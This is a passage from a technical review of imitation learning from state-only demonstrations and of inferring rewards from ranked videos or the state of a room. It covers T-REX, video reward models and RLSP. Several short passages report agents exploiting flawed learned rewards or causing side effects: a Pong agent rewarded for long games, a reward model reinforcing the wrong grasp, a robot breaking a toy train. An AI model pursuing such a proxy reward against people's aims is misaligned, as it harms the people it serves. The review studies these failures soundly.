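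| LWAIL | 108.8 | 90.4 | 106.5 | 90.5 | 99.1 |
| Expert | 113.2 | 88.4 | 106.8 | 117.0 | 106.4 |

GAIfO scores much lower here than its original results suggest. It cannot reuse earlier transitions, which puts it at a disadvantage when the amount of practice is fixed. LWAIL has the highest average, but Yang and colleagues were testing their own method, and both OPOLO and DIFO did better on Ant. Removing the learned coordinates lowered LWAIL's average to 74.4, below DIFO's, so the Wasserstein distance alone does not explain LWAIL's success.

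A million steps is modest for a simulator, but at ten steps per second it would take a real car about 28 hours, and the car would drive badly for much of that time. One way to use practice more efficiently is to calculate how a small change to each action would have altered the states that followed. *FOCUS* (Cândido Ramos, Blondé and colleagues, 2026) does this with a differentiable simulator, which supplies these derivatives along with the states. Training can then adjust the policy's actions directly to reduce the transport cost, instead of relying on many trials to find out which actions helped.

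Derivatives through long runs are unreliable, especially when feet repeatedly hit the ground. FOCUS therefore uses short stretches of movement and a learned estimate of later rewards. It compares each stretch with several random segments of the expert's recording and gives most weight to those that match best. Without this comparison, a robot lifting its left foot might get a signal to copy an expert lifting the right. In a test with segments half a stride out of phase, adding seven random alternatives reduced the average timing error by a factor of three to five.

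The researchers tested two versions of FOCUS on four simulated walking and running tasks, with eight demonstrations each. On every task, one of the two versions had the highest average score after a fixed amount of practice. The clearest difference was on a humanoid with 152 simulated muscles, where FOCUS came close to the expert and every method without derivatives, including LWAIL, stayed far below. On Ant, an optimal-transport method called OOPS was competitive with FOCUS for the same number of practice steps but took much longer to run. GAIfO fell short of the expert even on Hopper, in line with Yang and colleagues' results.

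Part of the advantage may come from the rest of the learning algorithm, because Cândido Ramos and colleagues also had to change the algorithm when they trained policies on the same rewards without derivatives and got lower scores. All four tasks involve repetitive movement, which suits a method that compares short segments. In a task with a brief but essential step, such as turning a key once, few of the randomly chosen segments would include that step. FOCUS also needs an accurate differentiable simulator of the robot and its surroundings, because practice in the real world doesn't provide the derivatives.

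## What missing actions cost, and when state-only learning still beats cloning

A state-only learner has to discover by trial the information that action labels would have provided. How much practice this takes depends on the number of actions and on whether the effect of one action helps predict the effects of others.

### A lock with 1,000 buttons

Suppose a lock has 1,000 buttons and only one leads to the state the expert reached. A cloner needs a single labelled demonstration, because the label is the button's number. A state-only learner is given the target state but not the button that produces it. If it presses the buttons in any order without repeating one, it needs about 500 tries on average.

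Now suppose the lock has $H$ such stages. A wrong button leads to a dead end, where the lock still accepts presses but never opens. The state-only learner can check its progress after every press, so it finds the right button for one stage before moving on to the next. This takes about $500H$ tries, or 5,000 for ten stages. Each try starts with pressing the buttons already found, so ten stages take about 27,500 presses in total.

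A third learner has no demonstration and gets a reward only when the lock opens. It gets no reward for pressing nine right buttons and then a wrong one, just as it gets none for pressing ten wrong ones, so it has to search through $1{,}000^H$ sequences, or $10^{30}$ for ten stages.

The state-only learner doesn't know the wiring. If every stage had the same wiring, the learner could test each button once, before seeing any demonstration, and then work out the expert's buttons from every later recording. Behavioural cloning from observation relies on this. The lock is also harder to learn than most physical controls, because pressing button 411 teaches the learner nothing about button 412, whereas a learner that has tried steering a car by 5 and by 15 degrees can make a good guess about 10.

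### The gap between imitation with and without actions

The figure of 500 tries applies only when each button always has the same effect. Kidambi, Chang and Sun (2021), in *MobILE*, analyse a one-stage lock with random effects. Each button produces a random number with a standard deviation of 1, which becomes the next state. One button has a slightly higher average than the rest, and the expert always presses it. Unlimited recordings of the expert reveal this average exactly, but not which button produces it.

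The proof uses a family of $A$ such locks, where $A$ is the number of buttons. They differ only in which button is the good one, so the expert's recordings are identical for all of them. Any learner that makes $T$ attempts must, on at least one of these locks, fall short of the expert by a total of at least

$$\tfrac{1}{16}\sqrt{AT}.$$

The average shortfall per attempt is therefore at least $\sqrt{A/T}/16$. To get it below 0.01, the learner needs at least 39,000 attempts with 1,000 buttons and at least 39 million with a million buttons.

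Kidambi and colleagues cite a bound for behaviour cloning that grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions. Going from 1,000 actions to a million doubles that logarithm, from 6.9 to 13.8. They call the difference between cloning and state-only learning an exponential gap, meaning exponential in the number of actions. Their proof uses a task with only one decision, so it doesn't show that the gap grows with the length of the task. The two bounds also measure different quantities, demonstrations for cloning and practice for state-only learning. An engineer with few demonstrations and a fast simulator may be happy to let the learner practise more.

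### The gap between state-only imitation and plain reinforcement learning

Sun and colleagues' tree of forks is a lock with two buttons per stage, and it provides the comparison with the learner that has only a reward. The reward at the end of each path is random, and the best path is better than the others by $\epsilon$ on average. Whatever reinforcement learning algorithm it uses, a learner without demonstrations can then be made to pick the wrong path at least a third of the time, unless it makes at least

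$$\frac{2^H}{72\,\epsilon^2}$$

runs, where $H$ is the number of forks. With 20 forks and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is about 1.5 million. A learner that has watched the expert once needs two runs per fork, so 40 are enough.

This result holds only if actions have fully predictable effects, the expert takes the best path, and the learner can recognise the expert's state at every fork. If the two branches looked alike until the last step, the recording would be no better than a reward at the end. Conversely, a reward for each correct turn would help a reinforcement learner as much as the recording does, because both break one long search into many short ones.

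### How MobILE explores

In both results, a learner benefits from exploring systematically. Random exploration still finds the good button eventually, but with a standard version of it, the total shortfall grows as $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$. Ignoring constants, this makes the shortfall ten times larger after a million attempts.

Kidambi and colleagues designed MobILE to explore where it knows least. In each round, the learner runs its current policy and adds the states and actions to its records. It then fits a forward model $\hat P$ of what its actions do, which, unlike an inverse model, does not depend on which policy gathered the data. The learner next computes a bonus $b(s,a)$, which is large where the forward model is unreliable. Finally, it looks for a policy that matches the expert's states inside the model:

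$$\min_\pi \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_{\pi,\hat P}}\big[f(s) - b(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{expert}}\big[f(s)\big].$$

Here $d_{\pi,\hat P}$ is the distribution of states and actions that the policy would produce if the model were correct. Without $b$, the expression is the integral probability metric, in which $f$ penalises being in states the expert did not visit.

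Suppose $f$ gives a cost of 0.3 to the states on a familiar route and 0.5 to the states predicted for an untried action. Subtracting bonuses of 0.02 and 0.4 leaves net costs of 0.28 and 0.10, so the learner tries the new action. After a few trials the model has learned what that action does, and the action's bonus drops to 0.02. The learner then returns to the familiar route if the prediction of 0.5 was right, but keeps the new action if it leads towards the expert's states.

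The guarantee follows from the size of the bonus. Kidambi and colleagues set it high enough that, inside the model, every policy appears at least as good as it really is. The expert's policy therefore also looks at least as good as it is, and the policy that the learner picks looks at least as good as that, apart from errors due to limited expert data. If the chosen policy then does worse than the expert in reality, it must have gone where the model was wrong, and the new records improve the model there. With $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, $T$ practice runs and $N$ independently sampled expert states, the expected loss of the best policy found is at most about

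$$\frac{H^3|\mathcal{S}|\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|}}{\sqrt{T}} + H\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{F}|}{N}},$$

apart from constants and minor logarithmic terms. The left-hand term is the price of the missing actions, and the right-hand term is the price of having seen the expert only $N$ times. Keeping the left-hand term constant when the task doubles in length takes 64 times as many runs. This is only an upper limit, although the lower bound shows that the dependence on $|\mathcal{A}|$ and $T$ cannot be better. For one class of continuous systems, the number of features that describe the dynamics replaces the number of states and actions. This is the formal counterpart of guessing what 10 degrees does from 5 and 15.

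In the implementation, the bonus is the disagreement between two neural networks trained on the same records from different random starting weights. Using more than two networks made little difference. When Kidambi and colleagues removed the bonus, the learner either needed more practice or never reached the expert's level. The bonus has a drawback: it draws the learner towards whatever it has not tried, which on a real road could include driving into a ditch.

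### Costs that depend on the action

No amount of exploration helps if the expert cares about the actions themselves. Suppose a van can climb a hill at the same speed in second or third gear, but one of them wastes fuel. The recorded positions and speeds are the same for both, so the learner can find out by practising that either gear works, but not which one the expert chose. Kidambi and colleagues point out that this makes it impossible, without further assumptions, to learn to minimise an action-dependent cost from states alone.

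MobILE can handle a cost function that depends on two successive states, so adding a suitable sensor can solve the problem. For example, recording the fuel gauge would distinguish the two gears. A few demonstrations with labelled actions would also show which gear the expert chose.

### Inverse dynamics disagreement

The information that the labels add has an exact expression. Yang, Ma and colleagues gave it in 2019, in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*. Let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be how often the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $d_\pi(s,s')$ how often it moves from $s$ to $s'$. Let $I_\pi(a \mid s,s')$ be the learner's inverse model, the probability that it took action $a$ given that it moved from $s$ to $s'$. There are two ways to write how often the learner is in $s$, takes $a$ and arrives in $s'$:

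$$d_\pi(s,a)\,P(s' \mid s,a) = d_\pi(s,s')\,I_\pi(a \mid s,s').$$

The same equation holds for the expert, with $\pi^*$ in place of $\pi$. Divide the learner's equation by the expert's. If both act in the same environment with the same body, the factor $P(s' \mid s,a)$ cancels. Taking logarithms and averaging over the learner's steps gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(d_\pi(s,a)\,\|\,d_{\pi^*}(s,a)\big) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(d_\pi(s,s')\,\|\,d_{\pi^*}(s,s')\big) + \mathbb{E}_{(s,s')\sim d_\pi}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(I_\pi \,\|\, I_{\pi^*}\big).$$

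A learner with action labels can try to reduce the divergence on the left-hand side, while a state-only learner can measure only the first term on the right. The last term, the *inverse dynamics disagreement*, is never negative, so a state-only learner may be further from the expert than the first term indicates, but never closer.

If an expert picks the first of two actions 90% of the time and the learner picks it 50% of the time, their state-action divergence for that single decision is 0.51. How much of that divergence shows in the state changes depends on what each action does to the state.

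| Effect of the two actions | Divergence of state changes | Inverse dynamics disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Steering left always moves the car left, driving straight never does | 0.51 | 0 |
| Steering left moves it left 80% of the time, driving straight 20% (crosswind) | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Pushing a fixed tile with 10 or 20 newtons | 0 | 0.51 |

The disagreement is always zero if no two actions can lead from the same state to the same next state. Even actions with predictable effects can share a next state, as the tile example shows. The disagreement is also zero if the learner and expert choose in the same proportions among actions that share an outcome, as they always do when their policies are the same.

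In the crosswind example, the disagreement disappears once the learner matches the expert's movements exactly. The expert's car moves left on 74% of steps, and only the right policy, steering left 90% of the time, reproduces this figure. The learner does need more data, because an error of 3 percentage points in the observed movements becomes an error of 5 points in the steering. For the tile, every mixture of the two forces matches the movements perfectly, so the disagreement can remain forever.

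### Demonstrators whose movements the learner cannot make

The term $P(s' \mid s,a)$ cancelled in the derivation because the learner and expert had the same body. If a person demonstrates for a robot, the robot may be unable to make some of her movements. In the lock example, the expert would have a button that the learner's lock lacks, so the learner could search forever. Two projects from 2026 estimate which movements are feasible for the robot, one while the person is demonstrating and the other while the robot is learning.

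Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, first trained an inverse model and a forward model on records of the robot following random paths. People then demonstrated the task with a hand-held gripper that matched the robot's. For each demonstrated movement, the inverse model finds the command that should produce it, and the forward model predicts where that command would take the robot. If the demonstrated and predicted positions differ by $x$ in one direction, that direction scores $e^{-x/\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ sets the scale. The movement's feasibility is the average score over three directions and three angles of rotation.

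If the hand moves 5 centimetres in one step and the robot can move only 3, the gap is 2 centimetres. With $\sigma$ at 1 centimetre, this direction scores 0.14. If the other five components match perfectly, the average score is still 0.86, so a movement that is impossible in one direction can look largely feasible. A large gap can also mean that the models are inaccurate for movements the robot has never made.

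The handle vibrates when the person moves too fast or into a pose the robot cannot reach, and afterwards they can see their movement colour-coded by feasibility. The feasibility estimate is also used in training to reduce the influence of infeasible movements. In experiments with 15 participants and two tasks, imitation performance was more than 3.2 times as high as without the feedback. The robot's policy is trained by behaviour cloning on inferred actions, and Takahashi and colleagues use action chunking to make it less sensitive to errors in those actions.

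Feedback is no help with recordings that already exist. Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, instead judge each demonstrated state change by how much it resembles what the robot has done so far. While the robot practises, a network learns to compress and reconstruct the robot's own state changes. It reconstructs familiar changes well and unfamiliar ones badly. A demonstrated change with reconstruction error $e$ gets the weight

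$$w = \frac{\tau_{\text{high}} - e}{\tau_{\text{high}} - \tau_{\text{low}}},$$

cut off at 0 and 1, and this weight multiplies its contribution to the training of the discriminator in GAIfO. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.6, an error of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.25. The thresholds are percentiles of the errors on the demonstrations, and the percentile rises during training so that more of the demonstrations count.

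One test used a simulated point with a speed limit and 20 demonstrations along the same path, half of which exceeded that limit. Over 3,000 rounds, the average weight rose from 0.14 to 0.92 for feasible demonstrations and from 0.02 to 0.14 for infeasible ones. The point reached its goal in 90% of trials, compared with 15% for ordinary GAIfO. The researchers then recorded 30 human demonstrations of approaching and picking up an object, deliberately including fast and steeply tilted movements, and trained a four-legged robot in simulation. Training ran for 36,000 steps in each of several parallel simulations and used a walking controller that already worked. On the real robot, the policy succeeded in 30 of 40 trials, compared with 6 for GAIfO. The advantage would presumably be smaller if most demonstrations were feasible.

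This method cannot distinguish what is impossible from what the robot has not tried yet. On the lock, the expert's next state would look unfamiliar, and so get little weight, until the learner happened to press the right button. The rising percentile reduces this problem, but the method still steers the learner away from the unfamiliar, while MobILE steers it towards the unfamiliar. A method that combined the two might explore untried movements for a limited time before ruling them out, though neither group has tested one.

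### State-only learners against clones with labels

A state-only learner differs from a clone in two ways, because it lacks action labels and it practises in the environment. GAIL has both labels and practice, so comparing it with cloning shows the effect of practice, and comparing it with GAIfO shows the effect of the labels.

Kidambi and colleagues ran all these methods on simulated control tasks. GAIL and behavioural cloning from observation had the same number of practice steps as MobILE. The table gives MobILE's scores, scaled so that the expert scores 1.

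| Task | Steps per run | Demonstrations | Practice steps per round | MobILE's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.14 |
| Reacher | 50 | 10 | 100 | 1.01 |
| Swimmer | 400 | 40 | 800 | 1.25 |
| Hopper | 400 | 10 | 3,200 | 1.11 |
| Walker2d | 400 | 10 | 1,200 | 0.98 |

Scores above 1 are less surprising given that the experts were networks trained only up to a chosen score. MobILE matched or exceeded behaviour cloning on every task, even though the clones had access to the expert's actions. The clones also did very well on most tasks, which Kidambi and colleagues attribute to the fully predictable effects of actions in the simulations. MobILE's clearest win was on Swimmer, where it was ahead with both 10 and 40 demonstrations. However, its score with 10 varied so much between training runs (1.54, with a standard deviation of 1.1) that the comparison is weak evidence.

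They then added random disturbances to a 200-step version of CartPole and provided 20 demonstrations. Behaviour cloning failed to solve the task, while MobILE, which practised for 400 steps per round, solved it reliably. This seems to fit the theory's prediction that practice teaches the learner to deal with states the demonstrations cover poorly. However, behavioural cloning from observation also did better than ordinary cloning, both here and on the undisturbed CartPole. It uses practice only to infer the actions, so practice in recovering from errors cannot explain its advantage. Differences between the implementations might, since Kidambi and colleagues used the original code for that method and their own set-up for ordinary cloning. Disturbances during the demonstrations should also have helped ordinary cloning, as noise injection does.

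The comparison by Yang, Yan and colleagues is stronger evidence for practice. Every method had one demonstration and a million practice steps, and behavioural cloning from observation fell far behind the best of the matching methods. The comparison included no clone trained on the true actions. It suggests that when there is only one demonstration to clone, practice after the demonstration can help far more than good guesses about actions.

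State-only methods have also beaten clones for reasons unrelated to compounding errors. Radosavovic and colleagues' learner did better with inferred actions than with recorded ones when the recorded actions came from a hand unlike its own. Morin and colleagues' policies could learn from many more recordings than the clones, because only a few needed labels, and Ki and colleagues' method could ignore the failures that a clone copies. Morin's and Ki's methods needed no practice in the environment after the demonstrations, though both had some labels.

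Comparing GAIfO with GAIL comes closest to isolating what action labels add when a learner practises. Torabi and colleagues found that the two performed about equally well on most of their simulated tasks. On Walker2d, GAIL was well ahead with one demonstration but not with 25, and part of its lead with one may have come from GAIfO having to learn from video. MobILE needed less practice than GAIL despite having no action labels, but it also had a forward model, which GAIL lacked.

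This pattern fits the derivation above. In these simulators, different motor commands nearly always move the joints differently, so the inverse dynamics disagreement is probably small and the action labels add little to the state changes. The labels would matter more for a robot pressing on a fixed surface, or for a computer user who copies text without changing the screen. Since the advantage over cloning comes from practice, a team that has both labels and a safe place to practise has no reason to discard the labels.

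The table compares the main methods. "Growth" means the loss when each step has a cost of at most 1, except for FAIL, where the whole task has a cost of at most 1. "Mismatch" means the remaining distance between the learner's distribution and the expert's.

| Method | Resources | Growth of the loss with $H$ | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | labelled demonstrations | $H^2$ at a fixed error per step; $H$ with fixed data if the network can represent a deterministic expert; exponential in some continuous tasks | drifts into states outside the recording |
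| DAgger | labelled demonstrations, practice, an expert on call | $uH$ at a fixed error on the learner's own states | makes mistakes that even the expert could not repair |
| GAIL | labelled demonstrations, much practice | $H$ at a fixed mismatch | unstable training |
| Behavioural cloning from observation | state-only demonstrations, practice that can come first | as for cloning, with labelling errors added | mislabels actions that have similar effects |
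| Action codes from video | much video, a few labelled recordings | as for cloning | codes record the background instead of the action |
| GAIfO | state-only demonstrations, much practice | $H$ at a fixed mismatch | unstable training; right states in the wrong order |
| FAIL | state-only demonstrations, much practice | $H^2$ at a fixed error in matching each step | too little data for each step's separate policy |
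| MobILE | state-only demonstrations, practice, a learned forward model | up to $H^3$ with a fixed number of practice runs | errors in the model; exploration of dangerous states |

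## Inferring preferences from observed states

Most of the methods described so far try to reproduce what the expert did, or at least the states she passed through. A learner can instead try to infer what she wanted. Suppose a delivery driver takes the same route every day, and one morning a bridge on it is closed. A self-driving van that copies her has no example to follow, because she never faced a closed bridge. If the van has inferred that she wants the parcels to arrive on time and undamaged, it can plan another route. It can also drop habits that do not serve her aim, such as taking one corner too fast.

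The learner infers a reward function and then plans or practises to maximise it. GAIfO also trains on a learned reward, but that reward only measures resemblance to the expert. Inverse reinforcement learning usually looks for a reward function under which the demonstrations are close to the best possible behaviour. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, point out that this ties the learner's performance to the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator takes the corner too fast, the inferred reward has to rate fast cornering highly. To separate her aims from her mistakes, the learner needs other evidence, such as a ranking of better and worse attempts, or the condition of a place where she has been acting for some time.

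### Ranked demonstrations and T-REX

Brown and colleagues' method, T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), starts from state-only demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best. A neural network $\hat r$ assigns a number to each state, and the sum over a demonstration is its predicted total reward. If $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$, the network's probability for that order is

$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j) = \frac{\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r(s)}{\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_i}\hat r(s) + \exp\sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r(s)}.$$

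The loss is $-\log P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j)$, summed over all pairs. If the predicted totals are 3 for the worse demonstration and 5 for the better one, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. Swapping the totals lowers the probability to 12% and raises the loss to 2.13. A reward of zero everywhere would make any demonstration look optimal, but it gives every pair a probability of 50%, so training moves away from it.

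The learner can outperform the best demonstration because the reward follows a trend that can continue beyond the demonstrations. Suppose three recordings show a robot that walks 1, 2 and 3 metres before falling over, and the longer walks are ranked higher. A reward that increases with distance fits this ranking, and it gives the learner a higher score for walking further than 3 metres. However, the ranking supports the trend only over the range it covers. If someone ranks drives at 20, 30 and 40 kilometres per hour from worst to best, a reward that increases with speed fits the ranking, but it also scores driving at 150 above driving at 40.

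T-REX compares short clips so that a few demonstrations provide enough training pairs. For most of the Atari games they tried, Brown and colleagues paired clips only if the one from the better demonstration started no earlier than the one from the worse demonstration. Without this rule, the network might be trained to rate the opening of a good game above a late stage of a poor one.

For each game, partly trained reinforcement learning agents supplied 12 demonstrations, which the researchers ranked by true score. The network did not see the score on the screen. A new agent then trained for 50 million frames on the learned reward. The table compares its results with behavioural cloning from observation (BCO). The T-REX and BCO figures are the best averages over three training runs.

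| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, but a high score does not prove that the learned reward matched the aim of the game. In Q*bert, the learned reward poorly predicted the true score of unfamiliar play. The agent scored well because it found a repeatable way to lure an enemy over the edge, which no demonstration contained. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games, which the agent did not necessarily win.

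True scores rank demonstrations more accurately than most people would. When Brown and colleagues asked online workers to compare the same demonstrations, their labels agreed with the true ranking on 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. With these labels, T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. On simulated walking tasks, Brown and colleagues also ranked demonstrations by when the agent had produced them during training, assuming that it improved with time. The results were mostly comparable to those with true rankings.

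DI-engine, an open-source reinforcement learning library, includes its own version of T-REX. On a simulated moon landing, its agent scored about 200 after learning from demonstrations that scored about −50 at best. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) followed T-REX with theoretical results on when a learner can surpass its demonstrator, and showed that rankings can reduce the error and ambiguity in the learned reward.

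### Reward models for many tasks

T-REX learns a separate reward for each game. More recent systems train one vision-language model to score videos of many robot tasks against a written instruction. Much of their training signal again comes from time. *Large Reward Models* (2026), for example, takes 11 evenly spaced frames from each successful video and labels them with progress from 0 to 1.

Successful videos show what progress looks like but contain few examples of failure. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) added comparisons like those in T-REX. Its model also predicts which of two videos better fulfils the instruction. Some pairs contrast a success with a failure at the same task, others a video that fits the instruction with one that does not, and others a video played forwards with the same video partly rewound. All clips have eight frames, so the model cannot use length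 as a sign of quality.

The researchers tested versions of the model on 976 recordings from three institutions, none of which were in its training data. The recordings covered six kinds of body, including human hands, and three of the six were new to the model. The table's middle column gives the correlation between predicted progress and time in successful videos. The last column shows how well the model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. A score of 1 means the model ordered every pair correctly, and guessing would score 0.

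| Training signal | Progress within a success | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress labels and comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The same, with failed attempts added | 0.94 | 0.64 |

A model can follow a successful attempt almost perfectly and still be poor at recognising a failure. If there are no ties, a ranking score of 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order.

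In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) turned videos of successful robot attempts into examples of failure by cutting them short or changing the instruction. For example, a robot putting a pepper in a pot counted as failing to clean the pot. Their models score each attempt from 1 to 5. They kept the task descriptions in the training and test sets separate, then compared 22 models on 2,831 recordings. Their larger model had the lowest average error, 0.67 points, just ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.69, but its error was 1.39 on recordings of one two-armed robot. Without the artificial failures, their smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

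As a more practical test, Lee and colleagues used these scores to train a robot arm on two tasks that were new to the reward model. Success at moving a toy monkey rose from 5% to 50%, and success at opening a drawer from 10% to 80%. When a person judged each attempt instead, the arm reached 75% and 90%. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

In Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues' own comparison, Robometer's rewards raised a robot's success rate on a one-stage task from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes of practice, while RoboReward's raised it to 55%. RoboReward often gave the maximum reward when the robot picked up the wrong object, which reinforced the mistake. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) also stresses that a reward model must rarely score a failure as a success, and compares its own reward with Robometer's as the upper bound.

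A reward model can fail completely in an unfamiliar scene. In *RoboScape-R* (2025), a model that had not been trained on the scene gave a meaningless reward even for a successful attempt. Two recent designs stay closer to a demonstration of the task. *RARM* (2026) compares the robot's latest movements with a single reference video and rewards only forward progress that it detects with confidence. *Rank-Then-Act* (2026) trains a model on expert video to put frames in order, then keeps the model fixed. The robot earns more reward when the model's ordering of its recent frames agrees with their actual order.

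These models score how well a video fulfils an instruction, so the instruction has to specify most of what the person wants. A robot that knocks over a vase while fetching a cup might still receive the highest score, because people rarely think to mention the vase.

### What an intact vase reveals

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, propose that a robot can learn what people want by looking at a room they live in, because they have already arranged it to suit themselves. If a vase in a busy passage is still intact, somebody has probably been taking care not to break it.

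Suppose a woman has walked past the vase five times. On each pass, the chance that she breaks it is 0.02 if she cares about it and 0.5 if she does not. The vase survives all five passes with probability $0.98^5 \approx 0.904$ in the first case and $0.5^5 \approx 0.031$ in the second. If the robot starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{she cares} \mid \text{intact}) = \frac{0.904}{0.904 + 0.031} \approx 97\%.$$

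After a single pass, the figure would be 66%. It would stay at 50% if she had never gone near the vase, because the vase would be intact either way. For the same reason, the robot learns nothing from a carpet that looks the same whether or not people walk on it.

The robot usually does not know how often she passed. If zero and five passes are equally likely, it has to average over both. The chance of an intact vase is then about 0.95 if she cares and 0.52 if she does not, which lowers the probability that she cares from 97% to 65%.

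Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), does this averaging over every possible history. A person, Alice, acts for $T$ steps, and the robot then sees only the final state $s_0$. Her reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, such as the number of broken vases, and $\theta$ is the list of weights. The probability of the observed state is

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories}} p(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

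where the sum runs over all sequences of earlier states and actions that could have ended in $s_0$. The algorithm looks for the weights that make this probability high, while a prior favours small weights.

The policy $\pi$ in the formula is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that Alice chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, where $Q$ is the reward she can expect after taking it. She nearly always takes the better option when the expected rewards differ greatly, and chooses almost at random when they are close. This rule gives the two probabilities in the vase example. If Alice has two paths and the one round the vase is worth 3.9 more to her, she breaks the vase 2% of the time. If both are worth the same, she breaks it half the time.

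### Tests in small simulated rooms

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in simple grid worlds. The robot combined the reward it had inferred with an incomplete instruction, such as to go to a purple door. When a vase stood on the direct route, the robot went around it, although the instruction did not mention the vase.

Simpler safeguards that penalise the robot for changing anything also protected the vase. But in a room with a moving toy train, a robot penalised this way broke the train to stop it from moving. The robot with RLSP left the train alone, because a preference for any particular train position would not have helped to explain the state it observed.

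RLSP can also identify tasks for the robot to do. In one room, the robot saw two apples in a basket that had started empty, inferred that Alice wanted apples, and picked more. In another, a train was running and one of two batteries was gone. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and put in the other battery when the charge got low. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, because that explained the missing one almost as well.

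When the robot knew that Alice's route had never come near the vase, it learned almost nothing about the vase and walked over it. When it did not know where she had started, it avoided the vase, but only because it gave weight to routes she had not taken, some of which would have led her through the vase.

The inference also depends on how long the robot assumes Alice has been acting. If it overestimates this time, an intact vase becomes stronger evidence that she cares about the vase. Two apples in the basket become weaker evidence that she wants apples, since someone who wanted them would have picked far more than two in 100 steps.

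### Simulating backwards with learned models

With five possible actions and 20 steps, there are about 95 trillion action sequences. In a small grid world, RLSP can compute the sum exactly by handling all histories that pass through the same state together. A robot with continuous joint angles has too many states for this. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) introduces Deep RLSP, which instead samples plausible histories backwards from the observed state.

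Each backward step uses two learned models. The first predicts which action led to the current state, and the second predicts the state before that action. Another network, trained on recorded movements, provides the features that make up the reward, so nobody has to define them by hand.

To improve its estimate of the reward, the algorithm simulates backwards from the observed state for up to ten steps. It then simulates forwards from the state it reaches, using a policy that maximises reward under the current estimate. It adds up the features along each path and changes the reward weights in proportion to the difference between the two totals.

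Suppose we currently estimate, wrongly, that Alice wants the vase broken. The backward path ends with the vase intact, so the vase is intact in all ten states on that path. On the forward path, the policy breaks the vase after four states. The difference of six raises the weight on intact vases, and the weight stops changing once the two paths have the same number of intact-vase states on average.

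Lindner and colleagues tested Deep RLSP on robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They trained a policy on the true reward, took a single state from one of its runs, and gave Deep RLSP only that state and the simulator. *AverageFeatures* is a simpler method that rewards the robot for staying similar to the observed state and ignores history. GAIL received one complete transition, including the action. The figures are average true rewards over three training runs.

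| Task | Policy trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah, running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| HalfCheetah, running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hopper, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

Deep RLSP recovered roughly a third to a half of the achievable reward. On the running and hopping tasks, however, AverageFeatures did better without simulating the past. The observed state included the speed of every joint, so a single snapshot of a running robot showed its direction and speed. On the pendulum, Deep RLSP's score varied widely between training runs, and its models had also learned from recordings of an expert.

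Simulating the past was more useful for less obvious skills. From one state of HalfCheetah balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance in much the same way, though the robot sometimes fell over. AverageFeatures produced nothing similar. A state from the middle of a jump was less informative, and the robot hopped erratically until the algorithm had 50 states. Lindner and colleagues judged these skills by watching videos because their attempt to measure similarity was inconclusive.

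All the observed states came from trained policies, and Alice in the grid worlds was also a program. The experiments therefore show that the algorithms can recover a reward when the agent's behaviour roughly fits their assumptions. Recovering one from the state of a person's home would be much harder.

### What the methods assume about people

| Method | Opportunities | Knowledge | Rationality |
|---|---|---|---|
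| T-REX | the attempts differ in quality, and the difference shows in the recorded states | whoever ranks them can tell which is better | the demonstrator can be unskilled, but the ranking must be mostly right |
| Video reward models | the training videos include failures or good substitutes | the instruction covers what the person wants | people in successful videos make fairly steady progress |
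| RLSP | the robot can work out what Alice could have changed, and for how long | Alice knows what her actions do | she is Boltzmann-rational |
| Deep RLSP | a short simulated past is long enough to show her choices | the same as RLSP | the same as RLSP |

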